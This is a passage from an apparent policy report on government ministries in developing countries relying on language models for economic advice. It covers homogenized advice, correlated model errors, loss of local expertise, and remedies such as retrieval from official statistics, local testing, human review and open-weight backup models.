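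The World Bank expects personalized platforms to work only where they can draw on farmer and land registries, soil databases and digital identity systems, which poor countries often lack. Tenants and others whose plots appear in no registry could therefore get the generic advice these platforms were supposed to replace, while farmers with registered land and tested soil get advice tailored to their own fields. Collis and colleagues also found that gathering, checking and updating the farming advice took a lot of labor.

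## When many governments consult the same models

If every finance ministry in a region asks the same few models about its fuel subsidy, they could all make the same mistake in the same year. Researchers call this loss of variety in advice homogenization. One model can give similar answers to different countries, which is a problem for any country whose circumstances are unusual. Different models can also give similar answers to the same question, so a ministry that consults several may not get different opinions.

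### How similar the answers are

There is little evidence on how much one model's advice varies between poor countries. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) examined advice about computing careers in ten African countries. Several models reused a general template even when the prompt named the country. Their advice was written as if people worked only in English, recommended the same tools whatever the local infrastructure, and left out national policies. In the social budget test described earlier, two of the four models produced nearly the same budgets for Spain as for Germany.

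Governments that consult the same model may still get different advice, however. When Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked DeepSeek six times for a Spanish budget, the share for health ranged from 7 to 24 percent. Two ministries could therefore get quite different budgets by chance, rather than because their countries have different needs.

The best-known study of similarity between models, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), covers creative and everyday requests. It put 100 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, such as requests for a motto or a product description, to more than 70 models, 50 times each. Software scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. Answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. One model's repeated answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.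 Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, with a score of 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival Chinese and American developers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores lack a proper baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed genuinely different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But Jiang and colleagues hadn't asked people the same questions, so nobody could tell whether the models varied less than humans would.

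In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on questions closer to policy. They took 195 New York Times debates, in each of which invited writers had answered the same question, and had five models from different developers answer it too. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In 61 longer forums from the Boston Review, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent. The models also relied more on general, hedged reasons, while the writers gave concrete ones. Ordinary advisers would probably differ less than these writers did, because editors who commission a debate look for writers who disagree.

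The social budgets, the closest test on an economic question, show that the choice of model makes some difference. Claude's and DeepSeek's budgets for Spain followed very similar patterns, but Claude gave pensions 25.6 percent and DeepSeek gave them 16.4 percent. GPT-4o's budget was less like either of them, correlating at 0.80 with Claude's and 0.76 with DeepSeek's.

Models' factual claims have become more varied. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) had 27 models write about 155 topics and grouped the resulting 70 million claims by meaning. They measured variety as the number of different claims, all equally common, that would give the same diversity as the models' output. This number rose over three years for most model families and reached 2,621 for GPT-5, but a simple web search still reached at least 3,110. Giving the models search results to draw on increased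 variety by about 70 percent on average. The increase was larger for topics about the United States than for topics about many other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the United States. In five of the eight countries compared, the models' claims reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one.

None of these studies shows that governments' policies have become more alike, and nobody appears to have measured whether they have. Measuring this would be hard because governments copied each other long before ChatGPT and rarely record when they consult a model.

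Two studies have tested whether a model's views carry over into people's decisions. In an experiment that Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite, people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a politically biased model. Their budgets moved toward the model's bias, whatever their own politics. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for a similar influence on Metaculus, a website where experienced forecasters predict world events. After ChatGPT's launch, their forecasts didn't move toward language models' forecasts any more than new information would explain. But the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

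### Why asking more models helps little

A ministry worried about one model's errors might ask ten models and average their answers. How much this helps depends on how far the errors cancel out. Suppose each adviser's error is zero on average and has variance σ², and any two advisers' errors have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The average of N advisers then has variance:

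(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

On the left, Nσ² is the sum of the variances of the advisers' individual errors, and N(N − 1)ρσ² is the sum of the covariances between those errors. On the right, only the term (1 − ρ)/N shrinks as the ministry asks more advisers. The table shows how much of the original variance remains.

| Number of advisers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
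| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Suppose one adviser's estimate of how many people a subsidy cut would push into poverty is typically off by 100,000. Averaging the estimates of ten advisers whose errors are unrelated reduces the typical error to about 32,000 (√0.10 × 100,000). If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to about 91,000. Averaging even an unlimited number of such advisers would reduce the error no more than averaging 1.25 unrelated ones (1 ÷ 0.8). Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the models share, such as underestimating how much cash matters to poor families.

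Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models' forecasts would leave 85 percent of a single model's error variance.

That figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A surprising event therefore pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event its true probability would have perfectly correlated errors. But surprising events can't explain all of the models' shared error, because the human forecasters' combined predictions had about half the best model's average squared error.

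Questions with a definite answer avoid this difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so the majority outvoted a correct answer on 14.1 percent of the questions. A ministry would do better to use the best model than to poll many, but it can identify that model only by testing them on questions whose answers it already knows.

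*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

### Shared mistakes and missed lessons

Using the same model as its neighbors doesn't change a country's own expected error, but it can do harm by leading many countries to make the same mistake at once. If twenty governments underestimate the same risk, they may all need emergency loans in the same year, and an international lender may have planned for only two or three.

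Countries also lose the chance to learn from each other. Suppose a little-known way of compensating poor families works much better than the standard one, and any adviser has a 10 percent chance of recommending it. If ten countries have independent advisers and follow their advice, the chance that at least one country tries it is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If all ten countries follow the same answer from one adviser, the chance that any of them tries the better method is only 10 percent. On average, one country in ten tries it whether or not they share an adviser, so the immediate benefit is the same. But with independent advisers, there is often at least one country that tries the better method, and the others can see it work and copy it. When all ten share an adviser, they usually all choose the standard method, and nobody can tell whether another would have worked better.

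Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject most of the usual objections to it, including the claim that it shuts more people out of jobs. They take the loss of information and experimentation more seriously. In principle, a single system could avoid this loss by combining many different algorithms, but they doubt that this is practical.

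In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that a group can be worse off sharing an algorithm even if it is more accurate than whatever each member used before. In an invented example, two employers take turns hiring from three applicants, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either employer. Each employer's own interviewer ranks the applicants correctly 70 percent of the time and in reverse order otherwise. A shared algorithm ranks them correctly 80 percent of the time and in reverse order otherwise.

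| | Expected value to the first employer | Expected value to the second employer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate interviewers | 7.00 | 3.26 | 10.26 |
| Shared algorithm | 8.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

With separate interviewers, the second employer sometimes hires the star applicant whom the first one missed. The second employer's expected value is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 × 2) + 0.3 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) = 3.26. With the shared algorithm, the second employer repeats the first one's mistake and always gets the applicant worth 2. The total falls, even though the algorithm is more accurate. If neither employer knows who will choose first, each expects to gain by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off.

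This result applies less directly to governments, because two countries can adopt the same tax but two employers can't hire the same person. Export markets are a closer parallel. Advice to plant more cocoa may be right for one country, but if ten countries follow it, the extra harvest lowers the price for all of them. Models may be bad at avoiding this. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded making different ones, whereas people spread out across the options.

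Sharing an algorithm isn't always so harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that it doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the type of hiring market studied. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which prices and capacity responded to the models' decisions. The models' first choices were extremely concentrated, but whether they stayed that way depended on the market's rules. A falling cocoa price would likewise give some countries a reason to switch crops, although cocoa trees take years to bear fruit and farmers can't quickly undo the decision to plant them.

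### The Washington Consensus

Developing countries have received uniform economic advice before. In 1989 the economist John Williamson listed ten reforms that, in his view, most of official Washington thought Latin America needed. They included smaller budget deficits, a broader tax base, a competitive exchange rate, freer trade, privatization and secure property rights. Williamson called the list the Washington Consensus. In the 1980s and 1990s, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank required reforms like these as a condition of many of their loans, including loans to African countries.

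Critics such as Joseph Stiglitz argued that the lenders pushed similar reforms on very different countries, often too fast. Dani Rodrik pointed out that China had grown rapidly while departing from the list, and that growth in Latin America had been disappointing despite extensive reform. The World Bank's own review of the period, *Economic Growth in the 1990s* (2005), concluded that no single set of policies suits every country. Growth diagnostics, described earlier, was partly a response to this experience.

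The list also has defenders. Williamson complained that critics blamed it for ideas it never contained, such as letting short-term capital move freely across borders. In *The Washington Consensus Works* (2021), Kevin and Robin Grier found that countries with sustained reforms had about 16 percent higher GDP per person after ten years than they would otherwise have had. But governments choose when to reform, so some of that difference could have other causes.

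Uniform advice can also lead governments to adopt institutions in name only. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for states copying the form of successful institutions without their function. The term comes from harmless animals that look like dangerous ones. A government might pass a standard procurement law and open an anti-corruption agency while officials award contracts just as before. Donors encourage this because they can check that a law exists more easily than they can check that people obey it.

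Language models could make such copying much easier. A ministry can now produce a procurement law in the right style within minutes, without first talking to the people who would have to apply it. The invented references in South Africa's draft AI policy are a small example of form without function, because they made the document look researched but did not support its claims. There seems to be no research on whether access to language models leads governments to copy more institutions this way.

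### The case for shared advice

Much of the economic advice given to poor countries came from a few lenders and consulting firms, whose economists had often studied at the same universities. It is therefore unfair to compare language models with a world of independent advisers that these countries never had. Lenders could also withhold loans from governments that ignored their advice, which a model can't do. But the Washington Consensus was a published list, so critics could attack it. If thirty ministries get nearly the same memo in private chats, nobody outside may notice.

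If many countries use one model, its errors can be easier to find and fix. Hedden and Raghavan argue that researchers can detect hiring discrimination more easily in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. Similarly, a developer that corrected a model's assumption about cash transfers could improve its advice to every country that uses it.

Officials can also ask a model for competing views. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. When Kim and colleagues asked for diverse essays, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini. But many of the new arguments were ones none of the human writers had made, and a typical model still produced only about half of the writers' distinct arguments.

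Together, the five models covered 73.9 percent of those arguments, including 98.1 percent of the ones that several people had made but only 67.8 percent of the ones that just one person had made. A model can probably explain the main schools of economics, because textbooks cover them. It is more likely to miss an objection that only one official knows to raise, such as that the road used by a district's food trucks floods every year.

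Variety in policy is most useful on questions where the answer depends on the country, such as how to compensate poor families for expensive diesel. It has little value when the right answer is already known. For example, countries don't need to test again whether printing money without limit causes inflation.

### The loss of local expertise

A ministry can catch a shared error if its own economists know the country well. Much of that knowledge comes from routine work. A junior analyst who spends weeks cleaning a household survey learns which regions the interviewers missed and which answers make no sense. If a model does the cleaning, the ministry gets its tables sooner, but ten years later it may have no senior analyst who knows the survey's weaknesses.

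The World Bank warns that employers may not pay to preserve training for entry-level workers, because much of the benefit goes to the workers and their later employers. In American software and service industries, exposure to AI has reduced demand for entry-level workers more than for others. A ministry that regularly loses trained economists to banks and donors would have a similar reason to let a model do the junior work.

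Some of the clearest evidence that AI can weaken learning comes from Chinese schools. In the six months after students first used AI, they spent much less time on homework and their homework scores rose by 18 percent, but their monthly exam grades fell by 20 percent. Grades fell less for students who kept spending about as much time on homework. The early adopters later recovered part of the loss, and students who started using AI after them didn't have the same large drop.

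AI can also make it harder to recognize good applicants. Months after ChatGPT's launch, 60 percent of the applicants to a teaching fellowship in Ghana submitted at least one essay that software flagged as AI-generated. The teachers who reviewed the applications gave less credit for good essays when they suspected applicants had used AI. A ministry that picks economists partly on their written work would face the same difficulty.

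This is only indirect evidence about ministries. Most of the research the World Bank cites consists of small, short experiments with students in rich countries, and none of it follows government economists. AI can also build skills. Tools that give hints instead of finished answers have helped students learn, and an official who never took an economics course could learn a lot from a chatbot.

A ministry can become dependent on a model even if its staff keep their skills. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) warns that policymakers may come to rely, sometimes without knowing it, on systems they don't control and whose terms can change without notice. For example, a provider could replace a model while the ministry is preparing a budget, leaving it with estimates it can no longer reproduce.

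### Knowledge collapse and model collapse

The loss of expertise could spread beyond a single office. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is about how something works, such as a country's grain trade. Context-specific knowledge is what one person needs for one decision, such as whether to sell maize this week. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that people usually acquire both together, so they add to what everyone knows when they solve their own problems.

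If an AI gives good enough advice on a specific decision, people have less reason to study the problem and add less to general knowledge. In this model, general knowledge can eventually disappear when the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on learning. People can therefore be better off with a moderately accurate AI than with a very accurate one. Better ways of sharing what people learn always make them better off and reduce the risk that general knowledge disappears.

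*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how readily people stop learning, which nobody has measured. It also questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption is easier to defend for a data-poor economy than for mathematics, because someone has to visit markets and interview families to learn how the economy works. The article does report one sign of the predicted decline, a 25 percent drop in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

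Model collapse is a separate problem that affects the models themselves. Developers train new models partly on web text, and older models wrote a growing share of it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, rare information disappears first and the output then narrows.

A simplified calculation shows why rare facts are so easily lost. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a new model learns from 1,000 documents drawn at random. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, a later model that learns only from this one's output can't recover the fact. A fact in one of every ten documents would almost certainly appear in the sample. The American inflation rate is therefore much less likely to be lost than the price of cassava in northern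 Mozambique.

Language models can get worse when they are trained on text that other models wrote. Developers can largely avoid this by keeping the original human text and adding new text to it, as Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). But the old text can't supply figures for later years. If a ministry fills a gap in its statistics with a model's guess and publishes it, future models may learn the guess as an official figure.

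Relying on a few global systems could make such loops worse. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, is a theoretical study of how AI that combines people's beliefs affects what they learn. Replacing specialized local systems with one global system made learning worse on at least one issue. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every setting considered.

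## Which remedies fix which failures

No single remedy fixes failures at every step between a ministry's question and its policy. For example, looking up official statistics can correct a wrong inflation rate, but not an adviser's assumption that the state can find and pay poor families.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from official statistics | Wrong or outdated figures | Figures nobody collected, conflicting series |
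| Attached economic model | Missed knock-on effects | Old or poor data about the country |
| Adaptation to local languages | Misunderstood questions | Missing local facts |
| Testing on local questions | The choice of an unsuitable tool | Errors in any particular memo |
| Human review | Fabricated sources, unsuitable assumptions | Errors that nobody on the staff can recognize |
| Spending on statistics and analysts | Missing figures, weak checking | Anything needed this year |
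| A second supplier or an open-weight model | Sudden loss of access | Bad advice |

### Looking figures up instead of recalling them

Document search is one of the two main ways retrieval works. Software splits reports into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It then converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the model's input. *SDMX Chatbot* (2026), by the Bank for International Settlements, a forum for central banks, describes an assistant that splits and embeds technical documents in this way.

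Document search works better for rules and explanations than for figures, because the software matches text by meaning, and GDP tables for two different years have almost the same meaning. On the open web, the answer also depends on which pages the search engine lists first, an order that an interviewee in Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* calls "slightly arbitrary".

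The other way is to query a database. The model turns the question into a structured request, such as "Nigeria, real GDP growth, 2018 to 2025", and the database returns the published figures, so the model never has to produce the numbers itself. The IMF's StatGPT works this way.

The IMF also tested what happens without such a system. It asked ChatGPT 25 times for growth rates from 2018 to 2025 in the G7, seven large rich economies whose growth rates are some of the most widely published statistics in the world. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), 34 percent of the responses were correct when the IMF repeated the request within one conversation, and 17 percent when it started a new conversation each time. When the IMF loaded its own latest *World Economic Outlook*, which contains the figures, accuracy was 14 percent. That result comes from only five requests, so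 it doesn't show that the document reduced accuracy, but the document clearly didn't fix the errors.

The IMF says StatGPT retrieves the exact published figure "every time". That can help only if the model writes the right database query, which is difficult. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about the Netherlands that required them to find the right table among more than a thousand and write a query for it. For instance, a query to count the pupils at small Roman Catholic primary schools needs separate codes for the type, size and religion of the school. The best model, GPT-6, got the right result for only 10 percent of the English questions, and no model exceeded 5 percent in Dutch. On a measure that gives partial credit, the best score was 0.62 out of 1.

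A poor country's statistics office may publish far fewer tables, which would make the right one easier to find. But it may lack the staff to write definitions of the codes. The IMF wants statistics offices to provide databases that software can query, fuller descriptions of each series, and stronger rules for managing data.

A model can also retrieve the right figure and then misquote it. Solatorio (2025) proposes an automatic check for this in the World Bank paper *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*. The model tags each number with the database entry it came from, and separate software marks the number as verified only if the two match. If the database lists Philippine growth in 2024 as 5.7 percent and the model writes 6.2, the software doesn't mark the number as verified. The check takes very little computing time, but it compares only the numbers, so a model could copy 5.7 correctly, attach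 it to the wrong year in its sentence, and still pass.

No one seems to have tested how much retrieval improves answers about a poor country's economic statistics. The nearest evidence is the fact-checking study by Coelho and colleagues, in which models judged African news almost perfectly when given the right article but did worse with Wikipedia than with no source. The benefit of retrieval therefore depends heavily on whether the collection contains the answer and the software finds it.

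If nobody has surveyed which households use diesel, no query can return the figure. The best a tool can do is report that the figure doesn't exist, and a ministry should insist on one that does this instead of borrowing an estimate from a neighboring country.

Retrieval can't determine which of two published series to use. Software could check Nigeria's two debt ratios against their sources, one using the old GDP series and the other using the new. Good notes would identify the base years, but someone would still have to choose between the ratios. The new series is better for comparing today's debt with the government's limit, while a 20-year trend needs one consistent series, even if that is the old one. Definitions raise the same problem. Lageweg and colleagues point out that one table may include biomass in green energy while another excludes it, and neither is wrong.

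### Attaching an economic model

The best-supported remedy for missed knock-on effects is an attached economic model such as RIAPA-AI, although the test of RIAPA-AI largely assumed that the equations were correct. Each run is cheap, so the main expense is keeping the country's data up to date. When new national accounts or household surveys come out, someone has to rebuild the table of who pays whom, reconcile sources that disagree, and reconsider the assumptions about how people respond to prices.

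Old data can distort the results even when every equation is right. Suppose diesel made up 25 percent of trucking costs in the year the data describe, but makes up 40 percent now because the currency has lost value. If diesel prices rise by 20 percent, the model will calculate that trucking costs rise by 5 percent (0.25 × 20) instead of 8 percent (0.40 × 20). It will then underestimate the rise in food prices too.

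A ministry without such a model can still ask a chatbot to look for offsetting effects, describe what happens to the budget, and distinguish people who buy food from people who sell it. These instructions cost nothing, but nobody seems to have measured how much they help.

### Local languages and local tests

Adapting a model to local languages mainly helps people ask questions and understand the answers, which matters most for farmers who use voice services. The two adapted models in NaijaFacts still lacked facts about Nigeria. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that fixing this would take either a much larger model or training on African facts. A larger model looks like a doubtful fix, since the largest models also did badly on Nigerian statistics.

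Adapting an existing model is usually cheaper than building a new one. According to the World Bank, Singapore first set out to train its own models for Southeast Asian languages, then switched to customizing existing ones as better open models appeared. *African governments become customers for local AI* (AfricaNewsAnalysis, 2026) reports that many African developers also tailor existing models. A ministry that buys a "local" advisor should therefore ask which model it runs on and where its figures come from.

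Before relying on any advisor, a ministry can test it on questions about its own country. Staff could write 50 questions from their own records, on subjects such as last year's fuel imports, the number of households on the welfare register or the current base year for GDP. Two recent benchmarks suggest useful refinements:

- Some questions should have no answer in the available data, to show whether the tool admits this. *OGD4All* (2026), a test on data from the city of Zurich, includes 30 such questions out of 199.
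- Staff should save a copy of the data and decide how close an answer has to be. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) does both, so that later revisions to European statistics can't change the scores.

The ministry should also keep the questions private, because a future model might train on them if they appeared online.

The number of questions determines how small a difference the test can detect. If a tool's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the margin of error is about:

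2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a tool that is right 80 percent of the time, a test of 50 questions has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and a test of 200 has one of about 6. Fifty questions are enough to reject a tool that answers only a third of them correctly, but not to choose between two tools that score 80 and 75 percent. Writing 50 questions takes about 12 hours at 15 minutes each, and staff can reuse them whenever the supplier changes the model.

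The World Bank recommends setting such benchmarks before deployment, and reports that many governments in developing countries don't systematically evaluate their AI systems. But a local test covers only questions whose answers the ministry already knows, so a tool could pass it and then give bad advice on whether to cut the diesel subsidy.

### Human review and disclosure

A tool that does well on a test will still make mistakes, so someone has to review each memo. In July 2026, Fourie and colleagues at Stellenbosch University in South Africa published the CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency), which set out what policymakers should do.

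For a memo on the fuel subsidy, a named official would be accountable for the recommendation. Staff would trace the model's figures to their original sources and consult a specialist where necessary. They would also check who was missing from the model's analysis, such as minibus drivers or families not on any register, and look elsewhere for evidence about them. The ministry would choose its own model and data instead of accepting a supplier's defaults, and would remain able to write the memo without the model.

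Asking which groups have been overlooked is the practice most likely to catch an assumption that comes from rich countries. Retrieval can miss such assumptions because the retrieved documents may contain the same ones. But asking helps only if someone involved knows how people in the country live and work.

These checks take a lot of time in a small ministry. Suppose a memo contains 30 figures and 10 references, and each takes five minutes to check, for a total of 200 minutes. An economist who handles five memos a week would then spend nearly 17 hours a week on checking. By comparison, the World Bank cites a British trial in which an AI assistant saved civil servants 26 minutes a day, or just over two hours a week. Using an assistant to draft a long memo could save much more time, but checking could still use up most of the saving.

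The principles include no guidance on how to ration this work. A sensible rule would be to start with the facts that could change the recommendation, such as who uses the diesel and how many poor families the state can pay, and leave the date of the last reform until later. Fourie and colleagues also offer no trial showing that ministries make fewer mistakes when they follow the principles, so the case for the principles rests on reasoning.

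The last principle, transparency, requires officials to disclose how they used a model. Fourie and colleagues argue that undisclosed use isn't plagiarism, because the official hasn't taken another person's work. They want disclosure so that people can understand how officials drafted a policy, with more disclosure when a model contributed to the substance than when it only corrected the grammar.

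Their own paper discloses that a model helped collect and synthesize sources and wrote the first draft of the summary table. The World Bank's report names the models that labeled its data and the tools that shortened its drafts. Neither disclosure identifies which passages or figures need extra checking. A ministry could do better by marking each figure that came from a model and naming the person who checked it. Disclosure doesn't correct errors, but this would help the next reader decide which figures to check.

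Only 17 percent of the low- and lower-middle-income economies in the World Bank's survey had formal guidelines on generative AI in early 2026. Banning free chatbots might not help much. The World Bank cites a survey of more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, almost half of whom had uploaded sensitive work data to public AI platforms. In a finance ministry, such data could include an unpublished budget.

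### Paying for statistics and people

Many of the failures in this report occur because figures are missing and too few people can spot a wrong one. Spending on statistics offices and local analysts is the only remedy that addresses both problems. It also makes the other remedies work better, since retrieval, economic models and local tests all need local data.

The World Bank cites a study in which generative AI digitized large tables at one-fiftieth the cost of traditional outsourcing and cut the share of tables with structural errors from 61.4 to 0.35 percent. A statistics office could use this method to turn years of PDF reports into a database. Staff would still need to check a sample, because a table with the right rows and columns can contain misread numbers.

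Digitizing recovers only what someone once recorded. Governments can fill some gaps from routine records, such as tax returns and customs declarations, but the World Bank warns that some offices use the record-keeping systems more than others, so the gaps in the data aren't random. If city offices enter every transaction and rural ones still use paper, an AI trained on the records will mostly learn about cities. Informal traders may not appear at all. Governments still need household surveys and censuses to learn about these people, and both take years to plan and carry out.

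The World Bank argues that governments need staff who understand what users want, can judge a supplier's claims and a model's output, and know how the model, data and interface fit together, and that these staff rarely have to be leading AI researchers. They are still hard to recruit where the civil service has rigid job grades, slow hiring and little room to pay specialists more.

Togo has built such a team, with foreign help. During the pandemic, its government and researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, used phone records and satellite data to find poor people, and paid 154,238 of them about $20 a month. According to AfricaNewsAnalysis, this was 42 percent more accurate than choosing the poorest districts. Choosing districts is easier to improve on than the traditional methods that outperformed phone data in Bangladesh, so the result doesn't show that Togo could compensate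 every family hurt by a subsidy cut. The permanent laboratory that followed has worked with more than ten public agencies on over 70 projects, though that doesn't show whether decisions improved. Google's charitable arm has promised $2 million for the program, which plans to train 70 government data scientists.

Governments also have to keep paying for an advisor after they buy it. The World Bank warns that governments that treat AI as a one-off purchase may pay twice, first to build the system and then to repair it after it deteriorates. It recommends a permanent team with its own budget, small contracts that the government can move to another supplier, and the right for the government to take its data with it.

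### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Contract terms like these can't protect a ministry from an order by a foreign government. On June 12, 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

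Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*). The government lifted the order after the company agreed to further safeguards. Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026).

Americans lost the models for 19 days along with users abroad only because Anthropic had no way to separate the two groups. With a working nationality check, an American company could have kept its access while a ministry in Nairobi lost it.

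The practical harm to poor countries was probably small. Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order, so few ministries could have come to depend on them, and the order didn't cover the company's older models. A similar order against a model that a ministry had used for a year could interrupt work on a budget.

The rules for future models are also unclear. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the US government hadn't published its framework for advanced models, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether it would stop companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

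One alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A ministry that runs its own copy can therefore keep using the same model even if the developer withdraws or replaces it halfway through a budget. The ministry can also keep sensitive data on its own computers.

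The drawback is lower accuracy. In NaijaFacts, the open-weight models Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 answered only 15 to 18 percent of the Nigerian questions correctly in English, well below the three leading American models. In Yoruba they answered 2 to 5 percent correctly, compared with 19 to 24 percent for the American models. Newer open-weight models may do better, and retrieval could supply some of the missing facts, but a model that misunderstands a question will retrieve the wrong information.

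Large models also need expensive hardware. Afolabi and colleagues ran each of the two small adapted models on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it would need 29 such cards just to store them. The researchers ran the larger models on Amazon's cloud, and a ministry that did the same would again depend on a foreign company. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that Chinese developers give their models away and create dependence through the related services they sell.

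For most small ministries, the cheapest protection is probably to use the most accurate model they can afford and keep an open-weight one as a backup. They should run their local test on both and store their data and instructions in formats that work with either. If the main model becomes unavailable, staff will know roughly how much worse the backup is and which of its answers need the most checking.
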